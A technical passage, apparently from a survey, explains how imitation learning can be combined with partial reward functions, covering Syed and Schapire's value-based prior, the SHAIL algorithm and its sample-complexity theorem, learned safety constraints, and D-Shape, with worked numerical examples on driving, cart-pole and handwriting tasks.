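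The formula also shows how much a reward can reduce the information the expert has to provide. If α is very large and the learner considers only deterministic policies, the prior spreads its weight evenly over the 11,664 penalty-free ones. Picking out one policy from all the deterministic ones takes about 23.2 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one out of 11,664 takes about 13.5. The reward provides the difference, 9.7 bits, and the demonstrations have to provide the remaining 13.5, even if the learner is completely confident in the reward.

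If two policies have equal value and differ only in states the expert never visited, both factors are 1, and the odds between them do not change.

### Estimating the expert's policy

Rather than keep track of the odds between all policies, Syed and Schapire looked for the most probable one. Taking logarithms turns the problem into maximising

L(π) = sum over *s*, *a* and *t* of K(*s*, *a*, *t*) log πₜ(*a* | *s*) + αV(π),

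where K(*s*, *a*, *t*) counts how often the demonstrations contain action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, and πₜ(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives to that action. They called this a *penalised likelihood*, because the quantities exp(αV(π)) do not necessarily add up to one over all policies as true probabilities would.

Without the second term, the best estimate is the proportion of times the expert took each action. Suppose the learner has five recordings of one of the ten situations, and the expert took the right lane in four and the shoulder in one. That estimate is 80 per cent right lane and 20 per cent shoulder. With α = 50, it becomes 89 per cent and 11 per cent. The reward has less effect when there are more recordings, so with ten times as many in the same proportions, the estimate is 81.5 per cent and 18.5 per cent.

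The middle lane, which the expert never used there, gets no probability in either case, although the reward ranks it as high as the right lane. In a situation with no recordings, the first term vanishes and any choice among the free lanes is equally good, so the learner has to pick one without evidence.

Long episodes make the calculation harder, because the worth of an action depends on what the car does later. Written out in full, V(π) contains a number of terms that grows exponentially with the horizon. Bellman's equations shorten it, but they multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown values, which makes the problem non-convex and hard to solve directly. Syed and Schapire's algorithm instead improves the policy one time step at a time:

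1. It holds the policy fixed at every step except one.
2. It finds the best action probabilities for that step, which is a convex problem with a quick solution.
3. It moves on to the next step, returns to the first after the last, and stops when L(π) has almost stopped rising.

They proved, under a technical assumption, that the process converges to a stationary point, where L(π) is flat in every direction. This point could be a local peak rather than the highest one. In practice, they needed only a few iterations.

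SHAIL uses the same two quantities but makes agreement with the demonstrations a constraint instead of adding the two together.

### Mazes with duplicate actions

Syed and Schapire tested the prior in random mazes. Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid with the start in one corner, a large reward in the opposite corner and an episode length of 90. The learner could move in four directions, but each move had a 30 per cent chance of ending in a random adjacent cell. Obstacles filled 15 per cent of the cells and carried penalties averaging two-thirds the size of the goal reward.

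In most states of these mazes, one action was substantially better than the others, so the prior would have put most of its weight on a single policy. Syed and Schapire didn't expect such a prior to have any advantage over simpler methods, so they gave every action a "twin" with exactly the same effect. For each state, the expert picked one of the best actions at random and took it every time. With 900 cells and at least two best actions in each, there were at least 2⁹⁰⁰ equally good policies. No reward based on what happens in the maze could have revealed which twins the expert used.

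The learner also had an incomplete reward, which included the location and size of the goal but none of the obstacles. The expert's policy was optimal in the real maze, but under the learner's reward it scored well without being optimal.

Averaged over 50 mazes, Syed and Schapire's estimates with the value-based prior were closer to the expert's policy than the plain estimates were, for every α they tried over a range of three orders of magnitude. They compared this prior with a Dirichlet prior that Price and Boutilier had proposed, which favours the optimal actions in each state separately. With little data, the Dirichlet prior was more accurate for some settings of α, but it hurt accuracy as the data increased. They attributed this to the Dirichlet prior having to make one policy the most probable, which pulls the estimate towards that policy even when the expert follows another of equally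 high value. The value-based prior gives equal weight to policies of equal value, however different they are.

In another test, Syed and Schapire simulated less capable experts by altering optimal policies until their values averaged about 90, 81 and 73 per cent of the best possible. The prior became less helpful as the expert got worse, but it still improved the estimates when the expert was at about 80 per cent. In a further comparison, the learner also had to estimate how the maze responded to its moves. With few demonstrations, the prior made the estimates worse than no prior at all, and it helped only when there were more. Syed and Schapire suspected that the learner was calculating values from a poor model of the maze.

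These results support the logic of using a reward as a belief, but they are little evidence of how common ties are, because Syed and Schapire had to build the ties into their mazes. Judah and colleagues claimed that ties arise in the rewards people ordinarily write. Syed and Schapire also had no principled way to set α, except that it should generally be larger when the expert's value is higher, and a teacher may not know that value beforehand.

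### Common rules from people, the task from a reward

Judah and colleagues had the teacher write down what many good policies have in common and demonstrate the rest. Other researchers have done the reverse, using a reward to define the task and recordings of people to supply the common rules.

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that a designer can easily reward a robot for fetching something but can't list every ethical situation it might meet on the way. They proposed learning the ethical rules from recordings of people doing unrelated tasks, assuming that most people behave decently whatever they are doing. Their method compares the robot's policy with one estimated from the human data. The robot loses reward when it favours an action that people almost never take, and gains reward for an action that it tends to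 neglect but people strongly prefer.

In one of Wu and Lin's tasks, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 point for every other move. The shortest routes take 18 moves, and there are 48,620 of them, all with the same score. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving into a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is not, but the reward ignores both effects. With the human data, the robot learned to hurt fewer babies and comfort more, and it comforted more than the people in the data had. Wu and Lin explained that reinforcement learning let the robot plan further ahead than people who reacted only to what was next to them.

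In a driving task, the reward covered collisions and driving straight but not the injured cats lying in some lanes. The learner with human data hit far fewer cats than the one without, and its collisions and total reward did not differ significantly.

These experiments simulated people with programs that wandered at random and, in the milk task, followed the ethical rules 95 per cent of the time. Wu and Lin showed that a learner can recover rules from data that contains them, but they didn't test whether recordings of real people would contain the rules as clearly. Their added reward isn't the discounted change in a potential, so the 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will still take one of the shortest routes.

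Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treated the rules common to all tasks as hard limits. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table, but its owner may forget to say so. Their method starts with a known reward for each task and recordings of an expert doing it safely. If the expert passes up something that would have earned more reward, there is probably a rule against it. The algorithm repeatedly finds the policy that earns the most reward under its current guess at the rule, then revises the guess to penalise behaviour that is more frequent in that policy than in the expert's recordings.

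One task is usually not enough to infer what an expert must not do, because the learner can't distinguish it from what the expert had no reason to do. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. A network trained on one task learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

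Recovering the rule exactly requires far more. Kim and colleagues proved that when experts follow optimal policies and the rule actually constrains them, the learner needs as many sufficiently different experts as there are state-action pairs to determine the rule everywhere, which would mean fifty for the ten-situation example. They considered this too strong a goal and proved a weaker guarantee that, with enough randomly drawn tasks, a learner will be approximately as safe as the expert on average over new tasks of the same kind.

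These experiments show that demonstrations can supply common rules as well as personal style, provided they come from varied enough tasks. Judah and colleagues' division of labour is therefore a practical choice rather than a necessity. Variety matters because a single driver's recordings might show no collisions and a constant preference for the right lane, with nothing to indicate that avoiding collisions is a rule for everyone and keeping right is a habit.

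Even a well-learned rule may differ from the one a teacher would have written. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods find all the states from which failure is unavoidable, which is a larger set than the failures. On a highway, this set would include the moments just before a certain crash. A car with better brakes would have fewer such moments, so a rule learned from a car with worse brakes might be too strict for it.

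*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning common rules and personal preferences together. Its motivating example is a city where aggressive and cautious drivers obey the same speed limits. The method takes a mixture of recordings, unlabeled by expert, sorts them into groups, and infers each group's preferences. It forbids a state that nobody visited if doing so makes all the recordings sufficiently more probable. The developer has to specify the number of expert types beforehand.

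Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids with 20 recordings, half from an expert who liked walking on grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The method identified both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. Allowing for two types of expert hardly helped it find the squares forbidden to both on grids this small. It found 95.5 per cent of them on average, compared with 93.5 per cent when it treated everyone as a single type.

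It also forbade some harmless squares that neither expert had happened to visit. A written penalty for entering water would have left those squares open, because it would have depended on where the water was rather than where the experts had walked.

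## How can a learner use the reward without losing the expert?

SHAIL, an algorithm by Judah and colleagues, prioritizes the demonstrations by making agreement with them a constraint. To set that constraint, it first computes, without considering the reward, how well a policy could fit the demonstrations.

### The constraint

The driving state has 68 yes-or-no features, which allow up to 2⁶⁸ combinations, far too many for a table with an entry for each state. SHAIL uses *log-linear* policies instead:

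π_θ(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp( θ · f(*s*, *a*) ),

where f(*s*, *a*) is a list of features of the state and action, and θ is a list of weights. Each action gets a score, the weighted sum of its features, and actions with higher scores have higher probabilities. With one weight for each feature and action, a driving policy would have 68 × 3 = 204 weights.

The fit to the demonstrations is the *log-likelihood* L(θ), the sum of log π_θ(*a* | *s*) over all recorded pairs. It is zero if the policy gives every recorded action probability 1, and negative otherwise. The best fit that any choice of weights can achieve, L\*, is easy to compute because the problem is convex. SHAIL's task is then to

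maximise V(θ) subject to L(θ) ≥ L\* − κ,

where V(θ) is the shaping value of the policy with weights θ, and κ is the *slack*, the loss of fit that the learner may accept. Judah and colleagues set κ to 0.01 for each recorded pair and found that this cost little accuracy on the demonstrations.

A slack of 0.01 per pair lets the probability of a recorded action fall by about 1 per cent on average. For one driving demonstration of 200 pairs, the total slack is 2. Suppose a pure imitator can fit that demonstration perfectly, so that L\* = 0. Whenever a policy rates some other action at least as likely as the recorded one, the recorded action has a probability of at most one half, which uses at least 0.69 of the slack. SHAIL's policy can therefore rate another action that highly in at most two of the 200 pairs. Judah and colleagues were strict for a practical reason, which is that users become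 frustrated when a system clearly contradicts the examples they gave it.

### Turning the constraint into a weight

Problems without constraints are easier to optimise, so SHAIL moves the constraint into the objective. For a number λ ≥ 0, it maximises

V(θ) + λ( L(θ) − L\* + κ ).

This is a *Lagrangian relaxation*, and λ sets the penalty for a poor fit. The bracket is negative for a policy that violates the constraint and positive for one that more than satisfies it. Only the reward counts when λ is zero, but if λ is large enough, the fit dominates and the best policy satisfies the constraint.

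Let J(λ) be the maximum of this expression over all policies. For any policy that satisfies the constraint, the bracket is zero or more, so the expression is at least V(θ). J(λ) is therefore an upper limit on the shaping value of every such policy, and the λ with the lowest J(λ) gives the tightest limit.

SHAIL searches for that λ by starting at 1 and raising it until the resulting policy satisfies the constraint. It then searches between that value and half of it, trying the midpoint each time. If the midpoint's policy satisfies the constraint, the midpoint becomes the upper end of the range. Otherwise, it becomes the lower end. SHAIL keeps the policy with the highest shaping value among those in this search that satisfy the constraint.

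This search can miss the best policy even if every step of it works perfectly. Suppose only three policies were available and the slack was 2:

| Policy | Shaping value | L(θ) − L\* + κ | Satisfies the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | No |
| B | −0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | −1 | 2 | Yes |

B is the right answer, but no value of λ gives it the highest total. A has the highest total when λ is below 0.25, and C does when λ is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25, A and C tie at −0.5, and B is at −0.55. SHAIL would return C.

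### The inner loop

For each λ, SHAIL looks for weights θ that maximize V(θ) + λL(θ). It can leave out L\* and κ because they don't depend on the weights. It uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in a direction that increases the objective.

The gradient of the fit is simple. For a recorded pair, the direction that makes the recorded action more likely is

∇ log π_θ(*a* | *s*) = f(*s*, *a*) − sum over *b* of π_θ(*b* | *s*) f(*s*, *b*),

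which is the features of the recorded action minus the average features of the actions the policy would take. If the policy already takes the recorded action with near certainty, the difference is close to zero and the weights hardly move.

The shaping value has no such formula, because it depends on where the policy's actions lead. SHAIL estimates its gradient by running the policy in the simulator, with an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm called OLPOMDP. One round of the inner loop goes as follows:

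1. The simulator starts an episode in a random state, with a list *z*, called the *eligibility trace*, set to zero.
2. At each step the policy picks an action, and the learner multiplies *z* by a discount factor γ and adds ∇ log π_θ for that action.
3. The learner receives the shaping reward *r* for the step and adds β*rz* to the weights, where β is a small step size.
4. After the episode, the learner goes through every recorded pair and adds βλ ∇ log π_θ for the expert's action.

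The trace is a fading record of the policy's recent actions. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the car collides ten steps after changing lanes. The penalty makes all the recent actions less likely, but the lane change carries only about a third of the weight of the last action before the crash. A single collision doesn't show which action caused it, but over many episodes, actions that tend to come before collisions become less likely than actions that don't.

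The learner repeats these rounds many times from each of its random starting points. Several starts help because the shaping value makes the objective non-convex, so it can have several peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever is nearest. Judah and colleagues therefore claimed only to find locally optimal solutions that worked well in practice. Syed and Schapire's algorithm can also stop at a local peak. It needs a separate entry for every state and the transition probabilities, or estimates of them, while SHAIL needs only a simulator to run policies in.

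The learner can calculate L(θ) directly from the recordings, so it can always check whether a policy satisfies the constraint. If the optimiser does badly on the reward, the policy has a lower shaping value than it could have had, but it still fits the demonstrations. Errors in the traffic simulator are harder to detect, because the learner would maximise a simulated shaping value that the policy would not have on a real road.

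### How SHAIL differs from the value-based prior

For a fixed λ above zero, dividing SHAIL's objective by λ gives L(θ) + (1/λ)V(θ). Syed and Schapire maximised L(π) + αV(π), so the two objectives are the same when α = 1/λ. The methods search different sets of policies, since Syed and Schapire allowed a separate policy at each time step, but the important difference is how they set the weight of the reward against the demonstrations. With the value-based prior, the designer has to pick α directly, while in SHAIL the designer chooses the slack and the search finds a λ to match.

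In the earlier example of five recordings, four in the right lane and one on the shoulder, the value-based prior with α = 50 gave the right lane 89 per cent. If the learner has only those five recordings, SHAIL's slack is 0.05, and the policy with the highest shaping value within that slack takes the right lane 85.2 per cent of the time. This corresponds to an α of about 21.

When the data grows to 50 recordings in the same proportions, the value-based prior's estimate moves back to 81.5 per cent, but the constrained answer stays at 85.2 per cent. It stays there because the slack is now 0.5, so the learner can accept the same loss per recording as before. The corresponding α rises to about 208.

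So the reward's influence doesn't fade as demonstrations accumulate, although Judah and colleagues wanted the learner to converge to the expert's policy even when the reward conflicts with it. Even if SHAIL can represent the expert's policy exactly and has unlimited demonstrations, its action probabilities could still differ from the expert's by up to about 7 percentage points, averaged over the states the expert visits. Making the slack grow more slowly than the number of recordings would close this gap.

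One advantage of the constrained problem over a fixed α is that the designer need not worry about the scale of the reward, because multiplying every penalty by 100 doesn't change which policy has the highest shaping value within the slack. The published search loses some of this advantage because it starts at λ = 1 and never goes below half the first value that works. In the example with five recordings, the correct λ is about 0.05, but λ = 1 already satisfies the constraint, so the search stays between 0.5 and 1. The reward would then have almost no effect, raising the probability of the right lane only to about 80.6 per cent. With penalties of 100 points, the correct λ would be about 4.8, which the search could find.

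### Theorem 1

Judah and colleagues also proved a bound on how many demonstrations a learner with a shaping reward needs. The bound applies to a simplified learner that chooses from a finite set Π of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. After seeing *N* independent demonstrations, the learner keeps only the policies that agree with every recorded action and returns one with the highest shaping value among them.

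The *trajectory error* e(π) of a policy is the probability that it disagrees with the expert in at least one state of a new episode in which the expert chooses the actions. This measure is strict for long episodes. A policy with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of disagreeing with the expert at each step would have a trajectory error of about 18 per cent over 200 steps.

Let *K* be the number of policies in Π whose shaping value is at least as high as the expert's, including the expert's own. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy satisfies

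e(π) ≤ (1/*N*) ln(*K*/δ).

The proof begins with the fact that the expert's policy always agrees with the expert's demonstrations, so the learner can always choose it. The learner returns a different policy only if that policy has an equal or higher shaping value, so the returned policy must be one of the *K*.

Take any of the *K* policies whose error is greater than some ε. It agrees with the expert throughout one random demonstration with probability less than 1 − ε. The demonstrations are independent, so it agrees with all *N* of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−ε*N*). There are at most *K* such policies, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the demonstrations is at most *K* exp(−ε*N*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = (1/*N*) ln(*K*/δ), which completes the proof.

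The last step requires *K* to be fixed before the learner receives any data, which it is, because *K* depends only on the reward, the expert's policy and the set Π.

Khardon (1999), in *Learning to Take Actions*, had proved the corresponding result without a reward, with the size of Π in place of *K*. He imagined someone watching a friend win at an unfamiliar game with about fifty buttons and writing down which ones the friend pressed. It's not obvious that matching this record is enough to win, because a player's own moves determine which positions come up next. Khardon answered that two deterministic players who make the same choices throughout a run produce that run with the same probability. So if the learner would have copied all but a fraction ε of the friend's runs, its probability of winning is within ε of the friend's.

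The same reasoning limits how much expert reward the learner can lose. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that if the total reward in an episode always lies between 0 and *R*, the learner's expected total is at most *R* × e(π) below the expert's. The bound holds for any such reward, including the expert reward that the learner never sees.

### Counting demonstrations

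In the example of ten traffic situations, each episode is a single choice, so the trajectory error is the share of situations in which a policy differs from the expert's. Suppose the teacher wants 95 per cent confidence that the error is at most 10 per cent, which allows a wrong choice in one situation. Then ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and the theorem requires *N* to be at least 10 ln(20*K*).

| What the learner has | *K* | Demonstrations that suffice |
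|---|---|---|
| No reward | 9,765,625 | 191 |
| The reward, and an expert who never breaks its rules | 11,664 | 124 |
| The reward, and an expert who breaks a rule in one situation | 128,304 | 148 |

In the last row, *K* also counts the policies that make exactly one penalised choice. The expert now contradicts the reward in a tenth of all episodes, but the reward still removes nearly 99 per cent of policies and saves 43 demonstrations.

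The reward in the second row removes 99.9 per cent of policies but saves only about a third of the demonstrations, because demonstrations also remove policies very quickly. At an error of 10 per cent, a bad policy has at most a 90 per cent chance of surviving each demonstration, so about 23 demonstrations cut the number of surviving bad policies tenfold. The reward divides the number of policies by 837, a little less than three tenfold cuts, which saves 67 demonstrations. To halve the number of demonstrations needed, a reward would have to leave only about 700 policies, or 0.007 per cent of the original number.

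Judah and colleagues observed that demonstrations would be unnecessary if the reward ranked the expert's policy above all others. The formula still gives 30 demonstrations when *K* = 1, but the proof supports their observation because the expert's own policy can't be wrong, so *K* − 1 could replace *K* throughout.

The number of demonstrations the theorem gives is always enough, but it can be much more than the learner needs. In this example, a learner that fits the recordings can be wrong only in situations it hasn't seen. After 31 demonstrations there is a 96 per cent chance that at most one situation is still unseen, so 31 are enough for any such learner. The reward doesn't lower this number, because every situation has at least two free lanes and an unlucky learner could still choose the wrong one in every situation it hasn't seen.

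The reward helps on average. If a learner guesses at random in situations it hasn't seen, the reward lowers its error rate there from 80 to 60 per cent, because it chooses among only the free lanes instead of all five positions. To bring its average error below 10 per cent, it needs 18 demonstrations with the reward and 20 without it. The difference is small because the learner still needs demonstrations to know which free lane the expert chooses, and it can't infer that choice in one situation from a demonstration of another.

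However, the trajectory error counts every disagreement equally, whether the learner takes the middle lane instead of the right one or drives into another car. The bound therefore doesn't capture one benefit of the reward. After 20 demonstrations, the learner without the reward would still pick a shoulder or an occupied lane in nearly 6 per cent of episodes, while the learner with the reward would never do so.

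### From the simplified learner to SHAIL

Theorem 1 assumes that the learner maximises the shaping value exactly, which SHAIL can't guarantee. Judah and colleagues pointed out that the result still holds if *K* counts every policy that an imperfect optimiser might return. For instance, if the optimiser might leave one avoidable penalised choice in the ten-situation policy, *K* is 128,304 and the requirement rises from 124 to 148. At worst, *K* equals the size of Π and the bound matches Khardon's.

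Other differences are harder to fix. SHAIL's policies are randomised rather than deterministic, there are infinitely many of them, and the slack lets them disagree somewhat with the recordings. Khardon left open whether his result would extend to randomised strategies or noisy examples.

Foster and colleagues prove a version for experts who randomise. Their learner picks the policy with the highest log-likelihood, as the pure imitator does when SHAIL computes L\*. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two policies produce every possible episode with the same probability. If the set of policies Π is finite and includes the expert's, this error is at most (2/*N*) ln(|Π|/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For log-linear policies with *d* weights, the bound is roughly proportional to *d*/*N*.

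This dependence on *d* matters for driving. If Π contained every deterministic policy for a table of just a million states with three actions each, Theorem 1 without a reward would require about 11 million demonstrations to reach an error of 10 per cent. A policy with 204 weights can differ from the expert's in far fewer ways. But Foster and colleagues' result doesn't include a shaping reward, and *K* is no use when infinitely many policies rank above the expert's. A theorem for SHAIL would need some other measure of how much the reward narrows the choice of policy.

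A learner can also need more demonstrations to match an expert who randomises. If the expert is deterministic, the bound on the learner's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, so doubling the number of demonstrations, *N*, halves the bound. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert randomises, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*N*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. They also prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general, even if the learner can question the expert during training.

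### Can the reward make things worse?

Judah and colleagues wrote that the worst-case bound "will never get worse with shaping". This is true for any reward, even one that is zero everywhere or ranks the expert's policy last, because *K* can't exceed the number of policies in Π. But the bound only limits how large the error can be, so two learners with the same bound can have very different errors.

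Suppose someone reverses the signs in the ten-situation example, so that the learner earns a point for choosing a shoulder or an occupied lane. The expert's policy then has the lowest possible shaping value, and every policy ranks at least as high, so *K* is 9,765,625. The bound is 191 demonstrations, the same as with no reward. But in every situation that the demonstrations don't cover, the learner picks a shoulder or an occupied lane. After 20 demonstrations it would do so in about 12 per cent of episodes, twice as often as a learner that guessed at random.

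A well-meant reward can make a learner's policy worse. Suppose a learner trained on a few recordings of an expert keeps to the right lane whenever it is free. The expert does this everywhere, so the learner's policy is already correct in situations it hasn't seen. The teacher, who believes that most drivers prefer the middle lane, adds a bonus of 0.01 points for driving there. If the learner can choose separately in each situation, it will move to the middle lane wherever that lane is free and the recordings don't rule it out. A smaller bonus would have the same effect, because where the recordings leave the choice open, the learner picks the option with the higher shaping value, however small the difference.

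The damage might be smaller with log-linear policies because the same weights apply in every state. A change that moves the car to the middle in new situations could therefore also make the recorded actions less likely and use up the slack. The protection this gives depends on the features, and Theorem 1 does not cover it.

A teacher can test for this problem by keeping some demonstrations out of training and checking whether SHAIL's final policy or a pure imitator predicts them better. SHAIL has to fit the imitator anyway to find L\*. However, the learner can't train on the held-out demonstrations, and the test covers only states that the expert visits.

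## What did the first experiments show, including with a wrong reward?

Judah and colleagues tested SHAIL on three tasks: driving on the simulated highway, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and reading handwritten words. In each task they compared it with an *imitator*, which fitted its policy to the demonstrations alone, and a *reward-only learner*, which maximised the shaping reward without any demonstrations. All three learners used log-linear policies and the same optimiser. λ was zero for the reward-only learner and in effect infinite for the imitator.

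They used three measures:

- *Training accuracy* is how often the policy picks the expert's action in the recorded states.
- *Test accuracy* is the same figure for new recordings of the expert.
- *Total expert reward* is what the policy collects on average when it runs by itself, scored on the reward that had produced the expert.

A policy that runs by itself can make a mistake and end up somewhere the expert never goes. The third measure reflects this, but the first two don't, because they use only states the expert visited.

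Judah and colleagues gave the learners increasing amounts of demonstration data, repeated each experiment 50 times, and plotted the averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals. They gave almost no numerical results in the text, so the curves are better evidence for which learner did best than for how large the differences were. The driving and cart-pole curves run to a "training data size" of 500, with no unit given. If the unit is one recorded state and action, 500 is only two and a half driving episodes.

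The shaping reward always covered less than what made the expert's behaviour distinctive:

| Expert | What the expert did | What the shaping reward scored |
|---|---|---|
| Driving 1 | Preferred the right lane, didn't tailgate, followed at a safe distance | Collisions and shoulder driving |
| Driving 2 | Tailgated small cars but not large ones | Collisions and shoulder driving |
| Cart-pole 1 | Balanced the pole with the cart between −1 and 1 on the track | Whether the pole was balanced |
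| Cart-pole 2 | Moved the cart from 0 to −1 and balanced the pole there | Whether the pole was balanced |
| Handwriting | Gave the correct letter for each image | Rare pairs of letters |

### The reward-only learner

With the first driving expert, SHAIL nearly matched the imitator on training accuracy and beat it on test accuracy, especially when data was limited. It also collected more of the expert's reward. For the other driving expert and the two cart-pole experts, Judah and colleagues plotted only the expert reward, and SHAIL was again the best learner overall. They reported similar trends in accuracy.

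The reward-only learner at first had higher test accuracy than the imitator, so the two penalties contained information about how the expert drove. The imitator soon overtook the reward-only learner as demonstrations accumulated. SHAIL stayed ahead of the reward-only learner.

The example of ten traffic situations produces curves of the same shape. Suppose each learner copies the expert's recorded choice wherever it has one and guesses in the other situations. It guesses among the free lanes if it has the reward, and among all five positions if it doesn't. The table gives the average share of situations in which each learner would match the expert.

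| Recordings | Reward only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 28% | 46% |
| 3 | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 72% | 79% |
| 20 | 40% | 90% | 93% |

The reward-only learner never improves. The advantage of having both sources is largest at the start and shrinks as unseen situations become rarer.

In the cart-pole experiments, two policies with the same shaping reward could earn very different full rewards. The second expert's full reward gave 2 points per step for balancing the pole at the chosen spot and 1 point for balancing it anywhere else. A learner that kept the pole up in the middle of the track would get the top shaping reward at every step but half the full reward that the expert earned at the chosen spot. The first expert's reward deducted a point for every step the cart was out of range. A learner that balanced the pole with the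 cart at 1.5 would gain a point per step on the shaping reward but lose a point per step on the expert's.

However, none of the three measures is the shaping value, so the curves don't show whether the reward-only learner reached a maximising policy that differed from the expert's only in style, or whether its optimiser got stuck at a lower local maximum. Either could have happened in the driving task.

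### Handwriting

Ties are the clearest explanation in the handwriting task. The learner reads a word from left to right and picks one of 26 letters for each image, using features of the image and its previous choice. The shaping reward is −100 for each letter pair that is rare in English and zero otherwise. Judah and colleagues took the pair frequencies from published counts and chose the threshold for "rare".

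A policy could ignore the images and write "erere" for every five-letter word. Both "er" and "re" are common pairs, so it would never lose a point, and a policy that read every word correctly would score no higher. The reward does not connect the shape of a letter to its name, so better optimisation could not have helped the reward-only learner, which performed very poorly.

Judah and colleagues used one tenth of a 6,600-word collection for demonstrations and the rest for testing, and they plotted results for up to 150 training words. SHAIL eventually read more letters correctly than the imitator, but to their surprise it had no advantage at first. They believed this was because the early demonstrations lacked some letters. Neither learner could predict a letter it had never seen, and those failures outweighed other effects. Once the demonstrations covered the alphabet, the imitator began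 to produce rare letter pairs more often, while the penalty taught SHAIL to avoid them.

This result suggests that a shaping reward doesn't always help most when demonstrations are scarce. A rule about letter pairs helps only a learner that can already narrow an image down to a few letters. The collision penalty doesn't depend on an earlier skill like this, because the learner can find out in the simulator which actions lead to crashes.

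### A penalty for the expert's own habit

Judah and colleagues then made the driving reward partly wrong by penalizing all tailgating while using demonstrations from the second expert, who liked to tailgate small cars. They thought teachers should expect such partial conflicts in practice.

SHAIL did worse with the wrong reward than with the original. It still closely matched the imitator on training accuracy and beat it on test accuracy and total expert reward. Judah and colleagues concluded that SHAIL could overcome the inconsistent part of a reward and still benefit from the rest.

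The reward was wrong about only one thing. The penalties for collisions and shoulder driving still suited this expert, as did the tailgating penalty for large cars. The test is good evidence about a mostly correct reward with one misplaced rule, but it doesn't show what would happen if most of the rules were wrong.

SHAIL's constraint preserves an expert's habit only in states where the expert has shown it. In a state with no recording, hanging back behind a small car avoids the penalty and has no direct downside. Shared weights may still extend the habit to such states. For instance, a single "small car ahead" weight for all lanes would carry tailgating from the right lane to the middle one, while separate weights for each lane would not.

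SHAIL could therefore beat the imitator on average and still lose the habit in new states. Suppose 40 states have no recordings, and each has two plausible actions. In 30 of them, one action leads to a collision or the shoulder, and the expert takes the other. In the remaining 10, the choice is whether to tailgate a small car, and the expert does. An imitator that guesses gets 20 states wrong on average, while a learner that follows the reward gets only the 10 tailgating states wrong. If the two counts were swapped, the imitator would still average 20 mistakes, but the learner that follows the reward would make 30.

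Judah and colleagues reported average accuracy and total reward, which show that the reward did more good than harm in this test. They didn't report how often each learner tailgated small cars, so we can't tell how much of the expert's distinctive style the learners kept.

### Experts made from rewards

Judah and colleagues trained the driving and cart-pole experts by reinforcement learning. For at least the first driving expert, their method estimated each action's value as a weighted sum of features. A log-linear policy also chooses actions using weighted sums, so it was probably well suited to copying such an expert. A human driver might react to things that the features leave out, and then no weights would reproduce the driver's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical to assume that the learner's set of policies includes the expert's, although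 much of the theory of imitation, including SHAIL's Theorem 1, relies on that assumption.

The experimenters also knew each expert's full reward when they wrote the shaping reward. In the cart-pole task, the shaping reward was essentially the expert's reward without the cart's position. A teacher working with a real person would have to guess which rules that person follows, and might be wrong more often than in the single conflict test.

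Each of these experts was trained on a reward, so some reward did lead to its behaviour, at least approximately and with the same training. The results therefore apply only to short, easily written rewards.

The comparison also leaves out some strong competitors. SHAIL practised in the simulator, while the imitator learned only from recordings. Later imitation methods practise too, including generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes as matching the expert's occupancy measure. Such a method can learn from its own mistakes without a written reward, so it might have closed part of the gap. Judah and colleagues also didn't run Syed and Schapire's value-based prior, because its algorithm couldn't handle problems of this size.

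### Giving the reward priority

SHAIL puts the demonstrations ahead of the reward, which is right if the teacher wants a copy of the expert. But sometimes the expert is bad at the task and the reward is reliable.

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) presents a method for that case that needs one demonstration, which can be poor and need not include the expert's actions. At each step the learner receives its own position and the next position in the demonstration, plus a potential-based bonus for getting closer to the demonstrated position. It also trains on reaching positions it has already visited, by treating them as goals after the fact. Because the bonus is potential-based, it doesn't change which policies are best for the task, however bad the demonstration is.

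Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape on square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30, where the learner started in one corner, had to reach the opposite one, and lost a point for each step. Some demonstrations went to the right corner, while others stopped at a wrong destination between 2 and 12 squares away. Over 30 training runs for each setting, D-Shape consistently reached the best possible return with every demonstration. They also tried adding a reward for staying near the demonstration to the task reward. This worked when the added reward had a modest weight, but with a weight of 25 the learner no longer converged to the best return.

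The demonstration still influenced which of the best policies the learner found. On the 20-by-20 grid, more than 35 billion routes tie for the shortest, at 38 moves each. The demonstration followed the bottom edge and then the right edge, and the trained learner mostly did the same. By D-Shape's theorem, the same actions are optimal whichever demonstrated position the learner sees. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will prefer the demonstrated route, and that preference must have come from the training process.

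Excellent demonstrations can also come from a different task. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, recorded 40 demonstrations of a robot arm inserting a peg into a hole shaped like the digit 0, then trained the arm on holes shaped like other digits. The arm received a reward only when the peg was fully in. Copying the recorded actions seldom worked because a different hole makes different contacts with the peg.

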